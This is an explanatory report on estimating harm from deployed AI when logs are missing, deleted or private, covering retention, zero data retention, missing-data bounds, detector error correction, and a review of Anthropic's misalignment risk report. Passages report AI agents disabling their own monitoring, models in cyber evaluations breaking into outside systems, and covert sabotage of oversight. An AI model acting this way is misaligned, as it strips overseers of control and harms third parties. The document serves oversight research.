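# Estimating harm from deployed AI when logs are missing, deleted or private

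## Which records a deployed model leaves and how they go missing

Estimating harm from deployed AI means working out how often models in everyday use injure, defraud or mislead people, from records that cover only part of that use. The basic record is the log, which stores what people asked a model and what it answered or did. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Prevalence is the share of conversations, users or actions in which a given harm or warning sign appears. Regulators deciding where to focus usually want this number most.

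Companies hold most of the logs, and outsiders see little of them. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this the "use case information gap," in which researchers could probe a chatbot for harms it might do but had no data on which of those harms were occurring. Providers have since published some studies of use, but *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that they generally do not share the data they collect. Secrecy is only part of the problem, since some useful information is not in anyone's files. According to the same report, a model's developer may have no access to what happens inside the applications that other firms build on it, and those firms may be unable to share their data for privacy or competitive reasons.

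### One chat request and one agent task

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email demanding payment of an overdue invoice. The chatbot belongs to a small software company, which forwards the request to a large AI provider and displays the reply. The most obvious record is the content of the request and the reply. The software company may keep a copy in the user's chat history, and the provider may keep another. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. The time a log is kept before routine deletion is called its retention period. Some product features store another copy until the customer deletes it.

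Records of a conversation also include metadata, which describes the conversation without including its content. Nicholas lists timestamps, session identifiers, the model version, errors, refusals, and what the user did next, such as asking for a new answer or flagging a bad one. Metadata is valuable because it is enough to count conversations even when nobody can read them. Telemetry is a broader term for any measurements a system automatically sends about its own use, with or without content.

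Providers also run automated classifiers over conversations, and the resulting scores can outlast the text by years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but when a classifier flags a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the score for up to seven. A five-year-old score may therefore refer to a deleted conversation, in which case nobody can check whether the classifier was right. After a year, the archive also contains mostly flagged conversations, because the violations that classifiers missed were normally deleted within the first month along with other unflagged text.

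None of this shows whether the email hurt anyone. Nicholas uses this example because the same text could serve a phishing scam or help with an awkward conversation about money between associates. If it was a scam, the evidence of harm is in the victim's bank statement or a police complaint, and probably neither mentions a chatbot. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, accordingly counts affected people as holders of information, alongside the companies that host models, application developers and users.

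An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, leaves different records. If a programmer tells one to repair a fault in a company's website, for example, its actions matter more than its wording. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models describes a timed record for each turn of work, which contains further records for every call to the model, every tool the agent runs and every wait for permission. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's steps are nested under the first one's, so the whole chain of delegation appears as a single trace.

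Agents also connect to other people's computers, which keep their own records. *Incident Investigations*, a series by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, draws on public traces of this kind. Its entries from autumn 2026 include reports of attempted hacks discovered on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web addresses, and of agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government sites.

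### How a record comes to be absent

Sometimes the record is never saved. Draft One, made by the police supplier Axon, drafts a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer edits the draft and pastes it into the department's system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, found in 2025 that the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. If the final report contains a falsehood, nobody can check the draft to see whether the model or the officer put it there. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches".

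The same investigation found that police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports they had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure line in each report. It searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, though the search did not reveal the errors in them. Police1 reported that a California law requiring police to preserve the original AI draft took effect on January 1, 2026. The text of the bill, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires them to keep the draft for as long as the agency keeps the official report.

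Other records are created but lost before they are stored. OpenAI (2026) described such a loss in its audit logs, which track administrative changes such as new users and new access keys. In November 2025, its engineers split one large service into several smaller ones and failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish its logs. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and no alarm existed for a drop in log volume. The losses continued until February 19, 2026, when customers complained. OpenAI rebuilt part of the record from other databases but could not recover the details of who made each change. Agent telemetry can also be lost without warning. If the receiving server is unreachable, Anthropic's software by default drops the data, and the agent keeps running with no error in the customer's application. In the stored data, such a failure looks like a period with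 few incidents.

Logs are ordinarily deleted on a schedule. The Decoder, a news site, gives 30 days as OpenAI's normal limit for keeping user content. In 2025, during a copyright suit by The New York Times, a US court suspended this scheduled deletion and made the company keep even chats that users had deleted. The requirement ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

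In many business settings, only the customer has a copy of the records, if anyone does. The agent records described above are sent only if the customer turns them on, and they go to a server the customer chooses. By default, they include durations and tool names but not the content the agent read or wrote. They also identify the account that called the model. For an application with thousands of users, this is the application's own account, unless its developer adds the user's identity. The equivalent arrangement for chat and other requests is zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The 2025 court order did not apply to customers with such contracts. ZDR became a point of competition in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic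 insisted on 30 days' retention for business use of two advanced models, while OpenAI tested a way to avoid such retention.

A provider can also hold logs that its staff may not read. OpenAI reserves the right in its guide to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models and to keep their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Humans may not review these logs unless the law requires it. Software can still check them for misuse, but people cannot simply read the logs to find out how often the software errs.

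The last kind of absence is a missing link between records that do exist. Two of Transluce's entries carry the note "Model and operator unknown". One concerns two automated workflows that used public web services to analyse a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from an AI benchmark. One of the workflows had spread its code across 42 web addresses. The activity is on the public record, and some provider may well hold the matching log, but without a shared identifier no one can connect the two. This case was harmless, but the same problem would arise with a fraud, where the victim's report would have to be matched to a provider's log of an ordinary-looking request for an email.

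### What a count of incidents is made of

All these losses enter an estimate at the same place. For any kind of harm and any record of it,

expected recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as conversations or agent actions. The harm rate is the chance of an incident on one such occasion, so its unit has to match: a rate per conversation goes with a number of conversations, and a single agent task may contain hundreds of actions. The recording probability is the chance that an incident which happened appears in the record. With N for exposure, the identity reads

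E[recorded] = N × P(incident) × P(recorded | incident).

The condition in the last term limits it to harmful occasions. A company that logs 90% of its conversations may log far fewer than 90% of the harmful ones, or nearly all of them.

A record might contain 500 incidents in one month and 250 in the next. If incidents arise independently, a monthly count that averages 500 seldom differs from that average by more than about 45, so this fall is too large to be chance. At least three changes could explain it.

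| What happened | Exposure | Harm rate | Recording probability | Expected recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 500 |
| Half the users left | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 250 |
| A new safeguard halved the harm | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Half the logging stopped | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |

Only the third row describes an improvement in safety. In the second row the remaining users are no safer than before, and in the last row nobody is. Metadata will often show whether the second row applies, since a provider that bills for use knows roughly how much of it there was. The harm rate and the recording probability are harder to separate because the count depends only on their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the expected count unchanged. Separating them requires information from outside the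 count or an assumption about why records are missing.

### Missing at random, and otherwise

Statisticians sort such assumptions into three classes, under names that have confused generations of students.

Data are missing completely at random when every record is equally likely to be missing, whether or not it involves harm. This happens, for example, when a provider saves storage by keeping a random tenth of its conversations. The harm rate in that tenth is an unbiased estimate of the rate across all conversations, though the smaller sample makes it less precise.

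Records can be "missing at random" even when their absence follows a pattern, as long as things the analyst can observe account for that pattern. For example, a provider might serve schools and banks, with a million conversations a month from each group. It logs 90% of the school traffic, where 0.2% of conversations involve harm, and 10% of the bank traffic, where 0.05% do. Within each group, logging is unrelated to harm. The logs contain a million conversations, of which 1,800 school conversations and 50 bank conversations are harmful, for a rate of 0.185%. The true rate is 0.125%, or 2,500 in two million. The pooled estimate is almost 50% too high, but the analyst can easily correct it by estimating the rate for each group separately and weighting the groups by their known traffic.

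No such repair is available when data are missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among cases that otherwise look alike. People who plan a fraud may prefer a service that keeps no logs, or delete their chats afterwards. A suspicion of this kind led to the 2025 court order. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge imposed it to learn whether the deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. Data can also go missing in this way without anyone intending it. Anthropic's agent software sends its telemetry in batches, and if someone kills the process before it shuts down properly, the unsent data are lost. An operator who kills an agent because it is wrecking a database may thus destroy the record of the last few seconds,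 which are the ones an investigator would want.

An analyst cannot tell from the logs alone whether data are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends entirely on the unrecorded values. The analyst can argue for one or the other by considering who the customers are and why they delete data. It is better to obtain a sample of the missing data, as the court tried to do.

### An invented provider

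The worked examples here and in later sections use a made-up company that handles 10 million conversations a month. It logs 7 million of them and keeps the logs for 30 days. The other 3 million run under ZDR, so the company knows how many there were but not what anyone wrote. The true number of logged conversations containing harm is 7,000, or 0.1%. A faultless reader of all 7 million would arrive at this number, but the company can't look it up because its detectors make mistakes.

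The total number of harmful conversations depends on how common harm is in the ZDR traffic, and the company's logs are the same whatever that rate is. If harm is as common there as in the rest of the traffic, the 3 million ZDR conversations include 3,000 harmful ones, the total is 10,000, and the recording probability is 70%, the same as the share of traffic that the company logs. If people with something to hide have gathered under ZDR and harm is three times as common there, the ZDR conversations include 9,000 harmful ones, the total is 16,000, and the logs hold only 44% of them. Harm could also be rarer under ZDR. OpenAI, for one, grants ZDR only to customers it has approved, and vetted businesses may behave better than the general public. At a third of the ordinary rate, the ZDR conversations would include 1,000 harmful ones, and the logs would hold 88% of the total.

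## Bounds on harm in traffic that was not logged

The three guesses about the invented provider's ZDR traffic gave totals of 8,000, 10,000 and 16,000 harmful conversations a month. Since 1989 the economist Charles Manski has worked on what researchers can conclude from data without such guesses. The result is usually a pair of bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and any stated assumptions allow.

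### The range without assumptions

Let r be the share of conversations that the provider logs, and p the share of logged conversations that involve harm. Let q be the harm rate in the rest, which nobody has observed. The overall rate is the average of p and q, weighted by traffic:

overall harm rate = pr + q(1 − r).

The provider knows everything on the right-hand side except q. Since q is a share, it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1, and putting in those two extremes gives

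pr ≤ overall harm rate ≤ pr + (1 − r).

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) derives this range for any random sample with missing outcomes and notes that its width equals the share of missing outcomes. For the provider, r is 0.7 and p is 0.001, so the harm rate lies between 0.07% and 30.07%, or between 7,000 and 3,007,000 harmful conversations in 10 million.

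The lower figure holds, apart from detector errors, because those 7,000 conversations happened regardless of what occurred under zero data retention (ZDR). The upper figure assumes that every conversation under a ZDR contract was harmful. This is implausible, but ruling it out requires assumptions about those customers for which the logs provide no evidence.

A small gap in the logs matters more when the harm is rarer. The upper bound is at most double the lower bound only if the unlogged conversations do not outnumber the harmful logged ones. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the provider could leave only about 10,000 of its 10 million conversations unlogged and stay within that limit.

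Statisticians were long reluctant to use ranges this wide. William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. Manski thinks researchers should report the wide range anyway and accept that they can conclude less than they would like. His approach shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions.

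### Why more logs of the same kind do not help

Suppose the provider read a random 10,000 of its logged conversations instead of all 7 million. It would expect to find 10 harmful ones but could easily find 5 or 15, and would then estimate the logged total at 3,500 or 10,500. Reading more conversations shrinks this error, and reading all of them removes it. The range would still be 30 percentage points wide, because logged conversations provide no information about q.

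Growth does not help either. If traffic doubled and the mix of customers stayed the same, the range would run from 14,000 to 6,014,000.

Economists call the error from reading too few conversations statistical imprecision, and they call not knowing q an identification problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that identification problems do not improve without a different and better type of data, such as data with less missing. If customers with a million ZDR conversations agreed to logging, and 1,000 of those conversations were harmful, the provider's range would become 8,000 to 2,008,000. A random sample of the unlogged traffic would narrow the range far more, because it would measure q directly.

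### What an assumption buys

Without better data, only assumptions can narrow the range. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

| Assumption about ZDR traffic | Harmful conversations a month |
|---|---|
| None | 7,000 to 3,007,000 |
| No more harmful than logged traffic | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Between half and five times as harmful | 8,500 to 22,000 |
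| Exactly as harmful | 10,000 |

In the second row, an assumption about direction alone removes almost the whole range. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used an assumption of this kind early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities had results only for people who had been tested, and the data could not rule out that everyone else was infected. Stoye assumed that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as uninfected people, and that the tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections. Under those assumptions, the data available by mid-April showed that the infection's fatality rate in Italy was well above that of influenza, contrary to widely reported speculation.

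Stoye's assumption was believable for Covid because people with symptoms sought tests. But someone planning a fraud would rather leave no record, so the provider can't use the assumption without first making a case about who its ZDR customers are.

### Reweighting by customer type

A provider knows what types of customer it has even when it keeps none of their conversations, so it can apply the correction used earlier for schools and banks. If N₁ is the number of conversations from the first type of customer and p₁ is the harm rate in that type's logs, and so on for the other types, then

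estimated total = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃ + …

An analyst can get the same estimate by counting each harmful logged conversation of the first type 1/r₁ times, where r₁ is the share of that type's traffic that the provider logs. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

Suppose consumers account for 5 million of the provider's conversations, all of them logged, and 6,000 involve harm. Businesses account for the other 5 million, of which 3 million run under ZDR. The 2 million logged business conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, a rate of 0.05%. Applying that rate to all 5 million business conversations gives 2,500 harmful ones, and 8,500 overall. This estimate is below the 10,000 obtained by applying the combined logged rate of 0.1% to all traffic, because all the ZDR traffic comes from businesses, which have the lower rate of harm in the logs.

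This works only if the data are missing at random within each type, meaning that harm is as common in unlogged traffic as in logged traffic. Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible unless an experimenter has randomly assigned people to groups. Businesses choose ZDR themselves, and their reasons may be related to the kind of work they do.

Comparing logged and unlogged traffic within finer categories can help. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers who use its models directly set retention separately for each workspace, a subdivision of their account, so one company can have both logged and unlogged work. Comparing the two would remove differences between companies, though the work itself may still differ because each company chooses what is logged.

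Reweighting also needs some logged traffic of every type. If every hospital had ZDR, there would be no hospital rate to apply. Outside researchers can have this problem with all business customers. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR on about 250,000 conversations each. All the conversations came from consumer plans, so reweighting them could not produce an estimate for businesses.

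An analyst who doubts the assumption can relax it gradually. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) keeps the weights but lets the odds of being recorded also depend on the unseen outcome, up to a limit the analyst sets. The paper notes that the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US funder of medical research, requires sensitivity analysis when data are missing.

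### The ratio d and its break-even value

The simplest version of this check uses one number. Let unlogged traffic be d times as harmful as logged traffic, so that q = dp. The invented provider's total is then

7,000 + 3,000d.

At d = 0.5 the total is 8,500, the same as the reweighted estimate. At d = 5 it is 22,000. In the worst case, every ZDR conversation involves harm, which corresponds to d = 1,000. Stoye used a similar measure for Covid, dividing the odds that infected people get tested by the odds that uninfected people do. When harm is rare, the equivalent ratio for logging is almost exactly 1/d.

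Nobody knows d, but the company may not need to know it to decide whether to keep ZDR. Suppose the company would end ZDR, and lose many customers, only if the total reached 50,000 harmful conversations a month. Setting 7,000 + 3,000d equal to 50,000 gives a d of about 14.3, which means one ZDR conversation in 70 would involve harm. If one manager believes d is 0.5 and another believes it is 5, their estimates of total harm differ by a factor of more than two. They can still agree to keep ZDR because both values are below 14.3, and anyone who objects would have to argue that d is above that.

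Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, describe this as reversing the usual order of analysis. The analyst starts from a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that would support it. If two assumptions are in doubt, the break-even point becomes a curve. For example, if detectors had missed half the harm in the logs, the logged total would be 14,000, the ZDR traffic would add 6,000d, and the break-even value would fall from 14.3 to 6.

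A break-even value is hard to interpret without a reference value. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) compares the two and treats a conclusion as robust if the break-even value is larger. The provider could take its reference value from differences among its logged customers. Logged consumers cause harm 2.4 times as often as logged businesses, so the break-even value of 14.3 is about six times that ratio. This is somewhat reassuring, but a difference between two logged groups may be a poor guide to people who hide their activity.

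Sometimes the break-even value of d falls inside the disputed range. For example, a company might consider a safeguard that would halve harm in all traffic worth adopting only if it prevents at least 7,500 harmful conversations a month. The monthly total would then have to be at least 15,000, which requires a d of at least 2.7. Manski recommends minimax regret here, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If d may be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, adopting the safeguard could at worst prevent only 4,250 harmful conversations, 3,250 below the threshold. Rejecting it could at worst leave 11,000 preventable ones in place, 3,500 above the threshold. The rule therefore narrowly favours adoption. If the highest plausible d were 4, it would favour rejection, so the company still has to argue about who uses ZDR.

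### Who ends up in unlogged traffic

The case for a low d is that customers need approval for ZDR at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also keeps the conversations of everyone on its consumer plans, so scam emails written from a personal account are in the logged traffic. But the provider approves only the company that signs the contract, and that company may have thousands of users the provider has never vetted.

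An accident at Anthropic was close to a test of what people do in an unmonitored channel. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting disabled the bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, gave feedback on the company's models. The same setting stopped the system from recording flagged traffic. The transcripts survived, so Anthropic later had one of its models search every human message for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

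Switching off monitoring evidently isn't enough to make misuse common in a channel. Good vetting can't explain this result, since many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped a malicious applicant. But the search covered only one rare kind of harm, among people who had taken a job and had not sought out a service without logs. It also can't be used to estimate d without running the same search on ordinary logged traffic.

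One argument for a high d is that misusers can avoid vetting by stealing access from a customer who passed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, from business software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. That key may not have come with ZDR, but a similar theft from a ZDR customer would put a criminal's requests in traffic that the provider considers vetted.

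Zero data retention (ZDR) might also raise the harm rate among the same users, because it weakens some safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for ZDR evaluate each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some agents have weakened the monitoring of their own work. Whether a record is lost can therefore depend on what the agent was doing.

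A single attacker could greatly increase d. The break-even value of 14.3 corresponds to 43,000 harmful ZDR conversations a month, and software using one stolen key would produce that many at one conversation a minute, day and night. So the average ZDR customer being trustworthy is only weak evidence that d is low. The provider would do better to look in its metadata for accounts whose volume suddenly jumps.

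The value of d can also differ between models. Since Anthropic began requiring retention for its most capable models in June 2026, customers who insist on leaving no record have mostly had to use weaker ones.

Published figures on misuse do not establish how much harm occurred in unlogged traffic. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but does not break them down by product or type of customer. The company's threat report covers its most notable cases, which the company says are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of misuse either.

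Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR), so it could compare how often they flag logged and unlogged conversations. The ratio would be a rough estimate of d, provided the classifiers make mistakes equally often in both. They may not, because a security firm testing its own defences can set off the same flags as a criminal, and under ZDR nobody can read the conversation to tell which it was.

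## Measuring rare harms when detectors make mistakes

The calculations so far assumed that the invented provider's logs contain 7,000 harmful conversations. The provider can't look this number up, because nobody can read 7 million conversations a month. Instead, an automated detector flags suspicious conversations, and people or a stronger model check a sample. The provider then has to estimate the number of harmful conversations from the number of flags, and the two numbers can differ greatly when harm is rare.

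### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Suppose the provider's detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 5,600 of the 7,000 harmful conversations and misses 1,400. It also flags 0.1% of the 6,993,000 harmless ones, which adds 6,993 false alarms, for a total of about 12,600 flags.

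Precision is the share of flags that are correct, in this case 44%. The detector correctly classifies 999 of every 1,000 harmless conversations, but most of its flags are still wrong because the logs contain 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Precision therefore depends on how common harmful conversations are, as well as on the detector. The same detector would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the conversations were harmful.

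### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p again be the share of logged conversations that involve harm. Flags come from harmful conversations that the detector catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong, so

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the detector would produce if all traffic were harmless. Dividing by the denominator mainly scales the remainder up to allow for misses. The provider's flagged share is 0.18%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.08%, and dividing by 0.799 gives 0.1%, the true rate.

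The correction works here because the provider uses the detector's exact specificity. With a wrong value, the same 12,600 flags would produce very different estimates.

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated prevalence | Harmful conversations in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.162% | 11,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 7,000 |
| 99.85% | 0.037% | 2,600 |
| 99.8% | −0.025% | −1,800 |

The last row is impossible because a specificity of 99.8% implies about 14,000 false alarms, which is more than the total number of flags. The provider at least learns that its detector's specificity is higher than 99.8%. But analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero, and if this provider did so, it would report no harm in logs that contain 7,000 cases.

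Errors in sensitivity change the estimate much less. If the provider used a sensitivity of 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 8,000 or 6,200.

The provider could measure specificity by running the detector on conversations it already knows to be harmless. With 15,000 of them, it would typically learn the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, which still allows any estimate from 2,600 to 11,400. Learning it to within 0.01 points would take about 380,000 conversations.

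### Checking the flags

Checking the flags themselves takes far less work. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 12,600 flagged conversations, they would confirm about 445 as harmful. Applying that share to all the flags gives 5,600 harmful conversations, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 7,000. Sampling error would usually change this estimate by less than 500. The provider doesn't need to know the specificity, because the reviewers remove the false alarms directly.

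Reviewers make mistakes too, but when they check flags, their false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. A reviewer who misjudged 10% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones would confirm 46% of the flags instead of 44%. If the same reviewer read all 7 million conversations, they would wrongly label about 700,000 of them as harmful.

Checking a sample of flags by hand reduces users' privacy, since strangers read their conversations. It also doesn't measure the detector's sensitivity, because the sample includes none of the harmful conversations the detector missed.

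### Finding what the detector missed

The 1,400 missed conversations are among almost 7 million unflagged ones, which is about one in 5,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain two of them on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none. Reviewers would also have to be nearly perfect, because a reviewer who misjudged a tenth of harmless conversations would wrongly report about 1,000 misses in that sample.

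Most detectors produce a score, and misses are more common just below the threshold for a flag, so a provider can find more of them by sampling more heavily there. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 1,000 of the misses. Reviewers who read a random 5,000 of these conversations would find about 50 misses. Each would count as 20, using the same weighting that corrected for customer type. The other 400 misses would be among the lower-scoring conversations, at a rate of one in 17,000, which is too rare to estimate from any affordable sample.

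A provider can measure sensitivity without this search by planting test cases. It writes or collects conversations it knows are harmful, mixes them into the detector's input and counts how many the detector flags. If the detector catches 400 of 500, its sensitivity on such cases is 80%, give or take about 3.5 points. Its sensitivity on real cases may be lower, because staff can plant only what they have thought of, and people who want to avoid detection will look for approaches that staff missed. If the detector caught only 40% of real harmful conversations, the 5,600 confirmed flags would imply 14,000 such conversations in the logs.

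In 2026, Anthropic missed an incident when it searched records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, tests in which a model attacks a practice target. Because of a configuration error, some models had reached the real internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests in which models also had internet access, and found a fourth incident there only while gathering material for METR.

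Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. The known incidents served as planted cases, but there were only four, and a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, so they were probably easier to find than an unknown incident would be.

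### A detector on unfamiliar traffic

Providers usually measure a detector's accuracy on test data and then use it on live traffic. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), shows how much can change between the two. The researchers built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious, presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships, and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. They counted these behaviours because psychological harm itself depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many conversations. The results are counts of warning signs, like OpenAI's published figures on self-harm.

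The team used a language model to write prompts meant to draw out each behaviour, and collected 47,062 responses from several chatbots. Separate model calls labelled every response for all eight behaviours, and one person checked 2,959 of those labels. The best detector was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute picks out candidates and a response counts as positive only if a large language model then confirms it. On test cases with human labels, the cascade averaged 86% precision and 76% recall (sensitivity). The language model alone had 80% precision and 78% recall, and needed almost four times as many calls.

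The researchers then ran the detectors on real conversations. People checked flagged responses from two collections, with these results:

| Precision on | Cheap classifier alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own test set | 76% | 86% |
| Conversations showing signs of delusion | 66% | 97% |
| Conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot | 38% | 76% |

The Replika figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 flags, but the drop for the cheap classifier is large. One likely cause is role-play, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Replika's replies often describe physical actions between asterisks, and the language model on its own marked 27% of all replies as claims to have a body. Without more human labels, the team could not tell whether those replies were marked correctly.

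Because the reviewers read only flagged responses, Akpinar and colleagues could not estimate recall or prevalence for any of the real conversations. A company that used the 76% recall from the test set to correct a count from its own users would be guessing.

The study also warns against assuming that a detector calibrated on one dataset will stay calibrated on another. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases it scores at 70% are harmful. Adding up its scores over all traffic to estimate prevalence gives far too high a figure if harm is much rarer in that traffic than in the calibration data. Suppose half the cases in the calibration data were harmful, but only one in 1,000 is where the detector is used. Even if harmful and harmless cases each looked the same as before, a case scored at 70% would now have only about a 0.2% chance of being harmful.

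A provider can find such a shift by checking a sample of its own flags. Akpinar and colleagues are reluctant to recommend doing this routinely because it exposes private conversations, and they suggest testing on synthetic and public data instead. That is a reasonable way to choose a detector, but it estimates prevalence poorly because the public data may differ from the provider's traffic in the same way that Replika's role-play differed from the training set.

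### What zero incidents shows

Some harms are so rare that a month's review may confirm none. If each of n conversations independently has a chance p of containing the harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one case. Statisticians call the use of 3/n as an upper limit on the rate the rule of three.

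If a detector catches every case and finds none in the provider's 7 million logged conversations, the upper limit on the rate is one in 2.3 million. A detector with sensitivity s can be expected to find only a share s of the cases, so the limit for n conversations becomes 3/(ns). At 80% sensitivity, finding nothing is compatible with almost four cases a month in the logs. At 10%, it is compatible with 30 a month. If the detector cannot recognise this harm at all, finding nothing sets no upper limit on the rate.

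The rule also applies to the search for misses. Finding none in 10,000 unflagged conversations gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the miss rate, so the remaining unflagged conversations could still contain about 2,100 misses.

This limit is too optimistic because harmful conversations are seldom independent. If the 7 million conversations came from 500,000 people, and misuse depends mainly on who is typing, then n is closer to 500,000. The limit becomes one misuser in about 167,000 users, and a single misuser might hold hundreds of conversations. Akpinar and colleagues also found clustering within conversations. In conversations showing signs of delusion, a chatbot that had displayed one of the behaviours was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to display it again in its next response.

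The rule gives no upper limit for the 3 million conversations under zero data retention (ZDR) unless a detector that keeps no content also runs on them. If the logs contained no incidents, the bottom of the provider's range would fall from 7,000 to 0, but the top would stay at about 3 million.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low as of July 2026. Such harm has never happened. One example would be a model using its access inside a company to corrupt the results of safety research. The dispute over the report is about how strongly a lack of observed incidents supports that conclusion.

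Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. This amounts to claiming that sensitivity is high, and much of the later argument depends on it. If Anthropic would notice serious sabotage, having seen none is good evidence that there is little of it.

The report supports this partly with evidence from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave. These models are a form of planted test case, and their misbehaviour was not subtle. Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to sabotage would probably try repeatedly, that many attempts would occur where the company monitors, and that noticing one would probably be enough for it to respond. This argument is strong if the attempts are independent, because a monitor that catches only 30% of them would then miss ten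 in a row less than 3% of the time.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

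The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that the publication process changed none of their conclusions.

The cybersecurity incidents give each side some support. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done, and its very large second search found no other cases as severe. This fits the view that misbehaviour by current models is easy to see once someone looks. But the company's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

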